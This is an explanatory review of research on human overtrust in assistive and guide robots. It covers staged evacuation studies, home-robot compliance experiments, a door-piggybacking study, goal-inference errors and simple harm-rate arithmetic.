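# Human overtrust in helping robots and how it amplifies robot errors

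## What overtrust is and how it can make a robot's error worse

Overtrust in robots is people's tendency to trust or rely on a robot more than its reliability warrants. It matters most with robots that help people, because the person being helped is often the only one who can stop the robot when it makes an error.

Suppose a man in his eighties finishes supper and tells his home robot to clear the table. On the table are two plates, a glass and three boxes of tablets, which he keeps there to remind him to take them. The robot wrongly infers that he wants the tablets cleared away too. It moves the boxes one by one to a high cupboard, without dropping any. The man watches and says nothing. Maybe he assumes that his daughter set the robot up to do this, or maybe he is only half looking. Either way, the harm required both the robot's error and his silence.

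### Trust, reliance and compliance

Research on trust in machines is older than home robots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on automated systems, including autopilots, ships and factory controls. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable.

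Roboticists later wanted a definition of trust that a robot's software could use. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) replaced vulnerability with risk because risk is easier to compute. Under their definition, a person's trust in a robot is the belief that the robot will act to reduce a risk the person has accepted by depending on it.

Wagner and Arkin (2011) had already worked through an example, the trust fall, an exercise in which one person leans back and a partner is supposed to catch them. They score a catch at 6 and a drop at −6. Staying upright scores 0, whatever the partner does. The same numbers fit the man at his table, if he can either leave the clearing to the robot or do it himself:

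| The man's choice | The robot clears what he wants cleared | The robot clears the wrong things |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the robot (trusting) | 6 | −6 |
| Clear the table himself (not trusting) | 0 | 0 |

The robot's conduct affects the outcome only in the top row, and the bottom row is the safe option. The man must also value good help above no help, and no help above having his tablets put in a cupboard he can't reach. When all these conditions hold, the situation calls for trust, and the man trusts the robot if he thinks it is likely enough to clear the right things.

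The risk he takes is the loss multiplied by its probability. Here the loss is the gap between the two outcomes in the top row, 12 points, so a robot that clears the wrong things one time in ten exposes him to a risk of 1.2. In the model of Wagner and colleagues, he then weighs that figure against his own aversion to this kind of risk at this moment. (With these particular numbers, leaving it to the robot pays on average as long as the robot gets it right more than half the time.)

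This definition partly matches what people ordinarily mean by trust. Wagner and colleagues had 128 people read short stories and judge whether a character's choice indicated trust. When a story met all the definition's conditions, 93% of the answers agreed that it involved trust. When a story broke at least one, only 66% agreed that it did not, so people use the word more broadly than the definition does.

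The bottom row includes a safe option, which is easy to overlook. A bedridden patient whose medicines only the robot can bring has no such option. Wagner and Arkin use the term "forced trust" for situations like this, in which every choice carries a risk that depends on the other party. An onlooker who sees the patient accept whatever the robot brings learns very little about what the patient believes.

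This is one reason to distinguish trust from reliance, which is what a person does with a robot's action or advice, such as following it or leaving the robot to work. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Workload, lack of time or a person's confidence in their own skill can affect whether trust leads to reliance. Compliance is narrower than reliance and means doing what a robot asks or instructs. The man at the table relies on his robot by letting it carry on, but he isn't complying, because it hasn't asked him to do anything. He would have complied if it had asked him to hand over the tablets and he had done so.

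The distinction between trust and compliance matters in experiments. In one online study that Wagner and colleagues describe, people could use a robot guide to get through a simulated maze, with a cash bonus for a fast exit. After a bad first round, they tended to report less trust in the robot but still followed it in the second. Their comments suggest that they thought a poor guide was better than none. An experimenter who recorded only their choices would have concluded that they trusted the robot as much as before. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) therefore measure both what people report and what they choose, and point out that other researchers have equated trust with compliance. People may also follow a robot because it is novel.

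### When trust becomes overtrust

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a robot and how reliable the robot is. Lee and See define overtrust as poor calibration in which trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as poor calibration in which trust falls short. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of their potential benefit. Overtrust can have more dramatic consequences. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

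The fact that a person followed a robot therefore doesn't show, on its own, that they overtrusted it. If a robot is right 99 times in 100, relying on it is sensible, even on the one occasion when it is wrong. But a person who follows a robot that is right only four times in ten, when a safe alternative is available, overtrusts it even if it happens to be right that day. In a 2016 experiment, people in a staged emergency followed a guide robot that they had just seen fail. This is relevant to overtrust because the failure gave them reason to consider the robot less reliable.

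Risk is the size of a loss times its probability, and a person can misjudge either one. The man may think his robot's errors are rarer than they are, or he may know how often it misjudges what to clear but not realise what a missed dose would do to him.

Overtrust can also do damage without changing whether a person uses the robot. Suppose the robot clears the right things 80% of the time. By the numbers in the table, leaving the job to it is still the better choice. Someone who thinks it succeeds 99% of the time will therefore make the same choice as someone who knows the true rate, but won't keep an eye on the tablets as that person would.

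Two further measures from Lee and See are useful for household robots, which may combine very different skills. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function. If a person's trust has low specificity, a robot that vacuums faultlessly may also be trusted to handle medicines. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in a robot's ability between tasks produce only small differences in the user's trust.

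### How a robot comes to pursue the wrong goal

Most helping robots that people meet in late 2026 still do one job, such as vacuuming a floor, mowing a lawn or carrying meals down a hospital corridor. Their designers set the goal in advance, and the user adds a schedule or a map, so a robot vacuum cleaner may clean badly but is very unlikely to pursue the wrong goal.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which engineers connect language models to robots so that the robots can take requests in ordinary language. The model may break a request into steps or write a program that the robot runs. It may also form the core of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. General-purpose models can now control robots without training for the task, though much of this is still laboratory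 work. For example, in *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of a range of bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot.

A request in ordinary language rarely settles what the person wants, so the robot has to estimate it. Goal inference is that estimate, drawn from words, behaviour or context. One standard method starts with a list of possible goals and weighs each by how likely it was beforehand and how well it explains what the person said or did:

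P(goal | words) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal)

This can go wrong at the supper table, as an example with invented figures shows. The robot's software starts with a 70% probability that the man wants only the dishes gone and a 30% probability that he wants everything gone. It also assumes that someone who wants everything gone would say "clear the table" 80% of the time, and someone who wants only the dishes gone would say it 20% of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage gives 0.24 for everything and 0.14 for the dishes, so the robot chooses "everything" with only about 63% confidence. But the arm moves just as steadily at 63% as it would at 99%, so the man cannot see how close the decision was unless the robot asks or displays its uncertainty.

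The error is hard to guard against because the request itself was harmless. George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that robots need the judgement to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room". His example is hot water, which is fine in a mug but dangerous on someone's hand. A request to clear a table can likewise become dangerous when there are tablets on it.

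Psychologists divide human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, and when a robot makes them, some are easier for a bystander to notice than others. A slip is the right action carried out badly, as when the robot lifts a glass towards the dishwasher and drops it. A lapse is an action left out or frozen partway, as when the robot halts in the middle of the kitchen with a plate in its gripper. A mistake is an action carried out well but towards the wrong goal, as with the tablets in the cupboard. A bystander can hear the glass break and see that the halted robot is in the way, but a mistake looks like good work until somebody compares what the robot is doing with what they wanted.

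Guide robots can make mistakes of this kind too. Wagner (2021) warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that after large changes to a building, a robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. The robot might make no driving errors on the way there.

Pilot tests for the maze study by Robinette and colleagues give an early hint that people can take a long time to recognise such an error, or miss one in plain view, at least on a screen. In one version, the robot searched the whole simulated building except the place where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes, and the researchers dropped this version because the experiment would have taken too long. They also dropped a version in which the robot kept driving into a wall, because participants did not understand that it was colliding.

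A robot could in principle refuse a harmful goal by itself, but present models can't be relied on to do so. In the RoboHarm test, Sun and colleagues had six models run a real two-armed robot under instructions such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused only 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the position of the grippers, and three of them refused 41% of 252 trials when they commanded the joints. The same six refused 72% of matching requests in text. Training can help. In *HazardArena* (2026), a robot arm whose model had learnt only from safe tasks carried out 39.6% of hazardous instructions, and 0.4% after its developers added refusals to the training. But developers can add refusals only for hazards they have thought of. If a robot misreads a harmless request, there is no harmful instruction to refuse, so whoever is in the room has to catch the error.

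### From an error to a harm

How much that check is worth depends on the catch rate, the share of a robot's errors that a person notices and stops in time. Both parts count. A user who sees the tablets go and keeps quiet has caught nothing, and neither has one who speaks up after the damage. The errors that get through make up the harm rate:

harm rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot makes an error in 10% of its tasks and its user catches 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 go wrong, the user stops 80, and 20 errors get through, a harm rate of 2%. The manufacturer then halves the error rate to 5%. The user sees fewer failures, relaxes, and now catches only 40% of them. Of the 50 errors in the next 1,000 tasks, the user stops 20 and 30 get through. The harm rate has risen to 3%, even though the robot makes half as many errors.

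Overtrust amplifies a robot's errors by letting through ones that the person would otherwise have stopped. In the example, the robot's error rate halved, but harm still rose because the share of errors the user failed to catch tripled, from 20% to 60%. The better robot does less harm than the old one only if the user catches more than 60% of its errors. Even then, it does more harm than it would if the user still caught 80%, which would bring the harm rate down to 1%.

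However, a falling catch rate does not prove overtrust. Suppose the original 10% consisted of 8 points of slips, of which the user catches 95%, and 2 points of mistakes, of which the user catches 20%. The overall catch rate is the same 80%. If the engineers then remove 5 points of slips and nothing else changes, including the user's vigilance, the overall catch rate drops to 65% because a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to spot. The harm rate still falls, from 2% to 1.75%. For harm to rise while total errors fall, people must catch fewer errors of the same kind, or the robot must make more of the kind that people miss.

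The formula counts all uncaught errors equally, although missing a heart tablet is worse than misplacing a cushion. A fuller version would weight each error by the loss it causes. The formula also assumes that the user doesn't affect the error rate, which stops being true if the robot learns from the user's silence as if it were approval.

The arithmetic shows only that a better robot could do more harm. We need evidence to know whether people catch a smaller share of errors as robots improve, and whether the drop is large enough to outweigh the reduction in errors. If users stay about as watchful as before, fewer errors will mean less harm, and the worry about amplification will have been misplaced.

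## Following a guide robot in an emergency after it has failed

People who have just seen a robot fail have good reason to trust it less. To test whether they do, researchers have mostly staged emergencies in which a robot indicates a way out and the person chooses whether to take it. Someone who keeps following a robot after seeing it make an error is unlikely to stop an error they haven't noticed yet, so these experiments bear directly on the catch rate. Their results conflict. In an office building filled with artificial smoke, everybody followed a robot that had failed, but in an online maze with a simulated emergency, only about half did.

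### A staged fire in an office building

Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the best-known of these experiments, published as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). In the slides of a later talk, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, team member Alan Wagner reports that the researchers recruited volunteers at the university, paid them $10 each and did not tell them there would be an emergency.

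A wheeled robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side first led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it, according to GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a press release from the university's research institute. The robot guided half of the volunteers efficiently, but with the other half it went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before it reached the conference room.

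Behind the closed door, the volunteer completed a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. Meanwhile, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The alternative was the doorway the volunteer had come in through, which was marked with exit signs (*In emergencies, should you trust a robot?*, 2016).

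All 26 volunteers in the analysis went where the robot pointed, 13 who had seen it guide well and 13 who had seen it guide badly. The researchers had not expected this.

That count excludes four of the 30 people who started, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). Two never left the conference room, and the researchers removed another two from the study. If we count the two who stayed in the room as not following the robot, 26 out of 28 people followed it.

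Only 13 people had seen the robot fail, but all of them followed it in the emergency. If only three-quarters of people would follow such a robot after watching it fail, the chance that all 13 would do so is 0.75¹³, or about 2%. The true share, at least among people like these volunteers, is therefore probably higher than three-quarters. But the experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect of the failure. If the detour cut the share of followers from 100% to 85%, all 13 would still follow about one time in eight.

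The team then looked for a failure bad enough to put people off, and tested 16 more volunteers in three variations:

- For five volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them that it had broken down.
- Another five met an immobilised robot.
- For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers. Thirty-seven followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, the three variations must account for the other 11 followers, the two who waited and the three who left. Most of the six people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, so at most two took the safe way out.

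The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that only errors during the emergency itself stopped anyone from following the robot. The robot's behavior before the alarm made no visible difference, even when an experimenter had just said it was broken.

### What the volunteers knew and believed

The 13 volunteers had seen the robot fail at showing people to a meeting room, which is a different job from guiding them to safety, so following it in the emergency doesn't show that they ignored the evidence. One reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) called the result nonsense for this reason. The robot's label, "Emergency Guide Robot", described only the emergency job. Some of the volunteers reasoned similarly, since Engadget reports that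 they gave the label as their reason for following the robot.

The objection is partly fair, since a robot might steer badly on an ordinary errand and still have accurate locations for the exits. But a guide that can't find a conference room may have a poor map of the building, and a poor map could kill someone in a fire. The detour should have lowered a volunteer's confidence at least a little.

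The robot's detour may well have lowered the volunteers' trust without changing whether they followed it. Smoke filled the hallway through which they had entered, so a sensible person could doubt that the familiar way out was still safe. Suppose a volunteer is 95% sure before the detour that the robot will point to a usable exit, and only 80% sure afterwards. If the smoke makes them think the old door has a 70% chance of being usable, they will follow the robot in either case. When everyone follows, a count of followers can't measure how much the failure reduced trust.

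The main experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can still direct people after it has failed, but weaker evidence that they trusted it as much as before. The robot in that experiment also pointed to a real exit. Following the robot was much harder to justify in the dark-room version, where furniture blocked the way and a marked exit was available, but only six people faced that choice.

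The researchers had set up a choice between following a robot and following an exit sign, but some volunteers may not have made a choice in any ordinary sense. Wagner notes that they focused on the robot and that few of them noticed the sign. This makes following the robot look less foolish, but the safety problem remains, because a robot that draws attention away from the correct exit does harm even if nobody thinks highly of it.

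It is also possible that the volunteers did not believe the fire was real. The researchers raised this possibility, and the volunteers' low ratings of the emergency's realism give it some support, although their ratings of their own confusion changed noticeably. Someone who thinks the smoke is fake accepts no risk by following the robot, and so is complying with it rather than trusting it.

It's hard to say whether real danger would make people more or less likely to follow the robot. People in real fires tend to leave by the door they came in, and Wagner's slides connect crowding at such doors with the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died. That habit would make them less likely to follow a robot pointing the other way. But a frightened person with no time to think might welcome any guide.

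The volunteers may also have felt that they were supposed to follow. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot was standing in for the person who had told them to follow it. The Christian Science Monitor reports similar doubts from the researchers, who thought volunteers might have been polite or might have believed they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In GTRI's release, the team proposed that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. These explanations are difficult to separate when the robot belongs to the experimenter, but one way to do so is to tell people beforehand that they are free not to use the robot.

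### Two rounds in an online maze

In a maze study that Robinette and colleagues published in 2017, participants searched for the exit of a simulated office on their own computers. They came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. There were two rounds, each with a new layout, and before each one participants chose whether to have a robot guide.

The robot behaved in one of three ways. An efficient robot drove straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A circuitous one explored many wrong routes and took about 90 seconds. An incorrect one drove without hesitation to a corner with no exit and stopped there. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but the participants did not know that it would.

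The team ran the study once with money at stake and once with a pretend emergency. In the money version, 106 people could earn a one-dollar bonus in each round. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the emergency version, the team asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency. They "survived" only if they got out before a 60-second countdown ended.

Before the first choice, everyone saw examples of how a round typically ended. People earned about a dollar or survived with a good robot, earned nothing or died with a bad one, and earned about 50 cents or survived about half the time if they went alone. Anyone who cared only about the result should therefore have taken the robot only if they thought it was more likely good than bad.

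A single failure should matter a lot under those terms. Someone who starts with no idea how often the robot succeeds, and treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, should estimate its chance of success at one in three after one failure. That is worse than the odds of going alone. The volunteers in the smoky building had no figure for their odds of getting out without the robot.

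The results cover the 90 people in each version who chose the robot in the first round:

| Second round | After an efficient robot | After a circuitous or incorrect robot |
|---|---|---|
| Money version: used the robot again | 83% | 70% |
| Money version: reported trusting it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency version: used the robot again | 97% | about 50% |
| Emergency version: reported trusting it | about 90% | about 36% |

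Reported trust fell by 53 percentage points in both versions after the robot performed badly. In the money version, use of the robot did not fall with trust, and the 13-point difference in use between the failed robots and the efficient one could easily have arisen by chance. In the emergency version, use fell almost as far as trust did. The correlation (1 is perfect) between using the robot in the second round and reporting trust in it was 0.42 in the money version and 0.75 in the emergency version.

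The participants' comments help explain the difference. Only about half of the people in the money version ranked money as their main motive, and the rest were evenly split between saving time and having fun. Of the 42 who returned to a failed robot, 15 wrote that they were curious. People who follow a robot for fun or out of curiosity aren't depending on it as an evacuee would. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a cash bonus may be a poor substitute for danger in trust research.

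The emergency version is the better evidence that errors break trust, and people usually cite it as evidence of caution. But about half of its participants still went back to a robot that had just failed to get them out. Some were curious here too, and others expected the robot to do better the second time. Given the odds they had seen, most would have been wiser to go alone. Curiosity would probably matter less in a real fire, so one half may be too high an estimate, though it is still a large share.

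The kind of failure made little difference. People were about as likely to follow a robot again if it had stopped in an empty corner as if it had found the exit late. The researchers had expected the robot that stopped in the corner to lose more trust, because it never reached the exit.

### Why the building and the maze gave different answers

The robot failed at different tasks in the two experiments. In the maze, it failed to find an exit and then offered to find another, whereas in the building it failed to find a conference room and then pointed to an exit. A person who judges each of a robot's skills separately would give up on the maze robot but might reasonably give the building robot another chance.

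The failures also had different consequences. Participants in the maze lost a bonus or ran out of time to survive in the simulation. The volunteers in the building had an easier failure to forgive, since they lost only a minute or two on the way to a survey.

However, neither difference can be the whole explanation. Wagner describes an online version of the office evacuation in which 114 people went through the same events in the same order. A robot led them to a room, either efficiently or by a roundabout route, then an emergency began and they chose an exit. The detour was again an error on an ordinary errand, and it seems to have reduced people's trust in the robot, because the team went on to test whether apologies and promises could restore it. If the same events reduce trust online but not in the building, something about being there in person must matter.

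The obvious possible reasons people kept following the robot are the smoke, the alarm and the robot's presence a few steps away. GTRI's release suggests these reasons by contrasting the office fire with simulations that lacked a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But researchers were also near the hallway, and the volunteers had come to the university, taken payment and already followed this robot once because someone asked them to. A person at home can ignore a robot without disappointing anybody. Moving the experiment online removes both the danger and the social pressure, so we can't tell from comparing the two settings which of them kept people following.

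How the experiments presented the choice may also matter. The maze software asked participants whether they wanted the robot before the clock started. The volunteers in the building opened a door onto smoke and a robot that was already pointing. Nobody asked whether they wanted its help, and they would have had to think of any alternative themselves. Their situation is closer to how people would meet a guide robot in a fire, and to that of someone whose home robot is already carrying things away.

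The two groups also differed. The volunteers came from one technical university, and the researchers wondered whether young students might trust technology more. The online participants had a mean age of about 31 and more varied backgrounds. Either this difference or the setting could have made them more cautious.

Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments gave conflicting results, and they find it difficult to say which setting is closer to a real fire. Participants at home are unlikely to feel what people feel in a fire, but the volunteers who encountered smoke rated it as unrealistic.

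A later experiment at least makes it unlikely that the high rate of following in the building was due to a small sample. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in a study with a robot. The robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed it.

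That result shows how readily people follow a guide robot inside a building. It is much weaker evidence about how they respond to failure, because the experiment compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, not good guides with bad ones. As in 2016, the participants had come for a robot experiment, so a sense of duty could have influenced them. The sample was four times as large, which makes the figure more precise but can't remove a bias that both experiments share.

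### When there are other people to follow

Most of these experiments put one person alone with one robot. In a real evacuation, other people are usually present, and a person may follow them instead of the robot. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) reports that people tend to follow the crowd in an emergency and that a robot can reduce this tendency. It describes its experiments as exploratory, in a field that was then very new. Much of the earlier work consisted of mathematical models of crowds, and one project used robots as moving obstacles rather than guides, placing them near exits to make people flow through more efficiently.

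A robot that can draw people away from a crowd is useful when everyone is pressing towards the same door, but dangerous when it is wrong, because the crowd might otherwise have corrected its error. A person alone in a hallway has to notice the robot's mistake without help. In a group, one sceptic who heads for the marked exit could bring others along, though one confident follower could also make the robot look right. The 95% figure from the 2023 evacuation includes people who were in groups, which suggests that being in a group does not guarantee caution.

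People sometimes refuse a robot's help. In the emergency version of the maze, Robinette and colleagues found that about 30% of participants chose to go without the robot in the first round, before they had seen it make any error. Many explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. In a real building, people can also fail to follow a robot for reasons unrelated to how reliable they think it is, such as not seeing it, not understanding its directions, or following somebody else.

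A guide robot's instructions can be hard to understand. Before the smoke experiment, Robinette, Wagner and Howard tested different designs on 368 people, using virtual robots, remote robots and robots in the same room. According to Wagner, people couldn't tell where to go from a robot's movement alone, but several arms made its instructions easy to understand. The robot in the smoke experiment had pointing arms and a label.

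All 26 participants followed a robot whose designers had worked hard to make its directions clear. A robot that is harder to understand would probably attract fewer followers, whether or not it was right. This is an awkward problem for designers because clear signals help people follow bad directions as well as good ones, such as when the robot's arms point to a dark room instead of an exit.

### Virtual fires and virtual gunmen

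Of the experiments so far, only the one with six volunteers and the dark room combined a robot that had failed with visibly dangerous directions. This combination would be hard to test with real people in a real building. Virtual reality avoids that difficulty, and a team led by Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis at the University of California, Merced, has used it for a much larger study, published in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. The results below come from press reports.

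The fullest of these is in the Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня's *За роботом хоть в огонь*, which draws on an account in Gadget Review. In the study, 298 students toured a virtual building with a robot guide. The robot got lost twice and acknowledged its mistakes. Then a fire broke out or a shooting began. For the fire, the researchers added the smell of smoke and warmed the students with heaters.

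The robot then gave dangerous directions, and 59% of the students who received them followed. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also reports nearly three in five. When the robot was off, students looked for a way out on their own, so students didn't follow it simply because they had no idea what else to do.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), an earlier paper on a virtual testbed of this kind, describes such directions from the participant's point of view. In both of its scenarios, the robot leads the participant away from clearly marked exits. In the shooting scenario, the participant hears gunfire and screaming from inside a room. Once they are out, the robot stops at the end of a hallway and heads back to where the gunman left the building. In the fire scenario, the robot leads them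 along smoke-filled hallways while bystanders collapse around them.

The objection that following was reasonable is much weaker here. In the office building, the robot had made one detour on an ordinary errand and then pointed to a real exit, away from a smoky hallway. People have far more reason to stop following a robot that has got lost twice and is now leading them past exit signs towards danger. Holbrook describes the same pattern in UC Merced's *How I AI*, an interview about his laboratory. In one of the laboratory's studies, more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay.

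Disbelief in the emergency is a bigger worry in virtual reality than it was in the building. A student in a headset knows that the fire can't burn them, even if they feel warmth from the heaters, and may follow the robot to see what happens. Such curiosity was common in the online maze. It is also unclear how closely behaviour in a headset matches behaviour in a building. According to *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, no earlier study had checked whether people respond to a robot's guidance in virtual reality as they do in the physical world.

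We also can't tell from the 59% how much the errors affected whether students followed the robot, because the press reports mention no group whose robot had guided them perfectly. If nearly everyone would have followed a faultless robot, as nearly everyone did in the 2023 evacuation, the two errors may have put off a third of the students or more. If about 60% would have followed it, the errors made no difference. Still, most students followed a dangerous instruction despite two acknowledged errors, at least in a simulation.

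In the study, 69% of students followed a humanlike robot that gestured a lot, compared with 46% to 49% for less humanlike robots. Whether students followed was related more to how much they liked the robot than to how intelligent they thought it was. If they followed because they believed the robot knew the way, we might have expected perceived intelligence to matter more. Making a robot more likable doesn't improve its directions, so Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings.

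The gap between the robots also helps address the objections left open by the office experiment. Every student took part in the same kind of experiment, run by the same team, in a fire or shooting they knew was virtual. A feeling that they ought to obey the experimenter, or a belief that nothing could hurt them, should have applied about equally whichever robot they met. Those motives may explain why many students followed a robot at all, but not why about 20 percentage points more followed the one that looked and moved most like a person.

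## Deferring to robots at home, at the door and in judgement

When a robot in a quiet living room asked people to pour orange juice into a houseplant, most of them did. They had time to think, and anyone can tell that a houseplant doesn't need orange juice. People in a burning building, by contrast, have little time to think and may not know which exit is safe, so they could follow a faulty guide robot without trusting it much.

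### Odd requests from a home robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested 40 people in the Robot House, a realistic home at the University of Hertfordshire. Participants came one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so they dealt with the friend's robot instead.

For one group, the robot carried out the participants' selections correctly and drove smoothly. For the other, it got a selection wrong and occasionally drove in the wrong direction. It then made the same four requests of everyone:

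- Throw away a pile of unopened letters.
- Pour orange juice into a plant.
- Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe.
- Log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

People who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but were about as likely to do what it asked.

Of the 40 participants, 27 (68%) poured the juice. The University of Hertfordshire's press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, reports that almost 90% followed the robot's instructions. That is too high for the juice alone, so it is probably an average over several requests. If it covers all four, average compliance with the other three was above 95%.

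Salem and colleagues found that people were less willing to do things they couldn't undo. The lower figure for the juice fits this, since juice poured into soil can't be recovered, unlike letters thrown in a bin. However, the requests also differed in how much sense they made. Looking up a recipe is a normal part of making lunch, but there is no ordinary reason to pour juice into a plant. With only four requests, it's hard to tell how much each factor contributed to people's reluctance.

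The sample is also too small to show that the robot's faults made no difference. Suppose the two groups were equal in size, and 16 of the 20 people with the good robot poured the juice, compared with 11 of the 20 with the faulty one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large (25 percentage points) or larger about one time in six. The faults may well have put off a few people without the researchers detecting it.

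### Why the guests went along

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues sorted the reasons participants gave for their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 described acting more or less on autopilot. One of them "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Another six expressed regret, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. The researchers suspect that being in an experiment influenced more than eight, because they never asked about it directly.

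Few of these answers sound like trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that participants in trust experiments typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. Salem's team asked an open question instead, and most people talked about following instructions. Some said the novelty had absorbed them so much that they would have done anything the robot asked. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. A few brought up Milgram's obedience experiments. One participant mentioned trusting that somebody had programmed the robot properly.

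The participants also had almost nothing to lose, as one reviewer of the original paper objected, since the plant, the letters and the laptop belonged to a friend who didn't exist. Even a task that looked dangerous might not have made them feel at risk. Salem and Dautenhahn note in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI* that participants may feel safe just because they know an established university is running the study.

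The experiment is therefore better evidence about compliance than about trust. How far it applies to ordinary homes depends on how many people complied only because they were in an experiment. People who complied without thinking might do the same anywhere, or they might start thinking about what they were doing once the robot was no longer new.

Kannan, Yu and colleagues, a group of students at Carnegie Mellon University, later tried a simpler version in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* Their robot fetched household objects and then pointed to where each one belonged. The faulty version brought the wrong objects and pointed to silly places for them, such as the fridge for soap. As in the original study, people complied about as often with the faulty robot as with the correct one. But the reported average survey scores are all whole numbers or thirds, which suggests about three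 people in each group, so the study adds very little evidence.

In the student study, participants with faultier robots hesitated more, and before a risky task they often looked to the people running the study for confirmation. They were particularly reluctant to put a full bottle of dish soap in the bin. Someone alone at home with a robot has no experimenter to look to, which could make them more careful or could leave their doubts unanswered.

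### A robot that wants to come in

Salem and colleagues thought researchers could learn a lot from people who didn't know they were in an experiment, but expected nobody could get ethical approval for such a study. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) came close to this in *Piggybacking Robots*. On several evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard student residences and had it ask passers-by for help. The researchers approached people only after they had helped or walked on, and let them choose whether to be in the study.

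Piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secure door with that person's consent. Signs at every entrance discouraged it, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

The robot usually stood outside and asked, "Would you let me in?" In a second version, it carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and added that it was making a delivery. In a third, it stood inside and asked to be let out. The study covered 108 people, alone or in groups, in 72 trials.

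| The robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let it out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Let it in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Let it in with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The 19% figure may be low partly because some people had no worries about security but simply saw no reason to stop. Many participants said they didn't know what the robot was for. Letting the robot out is much less of a security risk than letting it in, yet only 40% did so, and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

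The cookies gave people a reason to help, and the share of lone individuals who did so rose to 76%. Almost everyone who saw the robot with cookies thought it was delivering them. Anyone can put cookies on a robot, so the box didn't prove it was legitimate. Booth and colleagues had expected a robot that looked legitimate to get more cooperation, partly because of Salem's experiment. They say nobody in that experiment carried out the tasks that breached digital privacy, but Salem's team report the opposite. The cookie result doesn't depend on which account is right, and it is much stronger evidence that an apparent purpose makes people cooperate.

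Groups were much more likely than individuals to let in the plain robot, often while laughing or discussing how strange or cool it was. In one group, someone asked the robot whether it had "swipe", meaning an access card. The robot just repeated its request, and the group let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that members of a group may have kept their doubts to themselves.

The most alarming result is that in 13 of the 15 trials where participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, they had helped it. Participants helped in only about half of the other 57 trials. It is less clear whether people already suspected a bomb when they let the robot in. The researchers asked those who had helped what concerns they had had, which is more likely to bring up a bomb than asking those who had refused why they refused. Some people may also have thought of the danger only when asked. Still, 13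 individuals or groups could name a very serious risk soon after opening a door for the robot.

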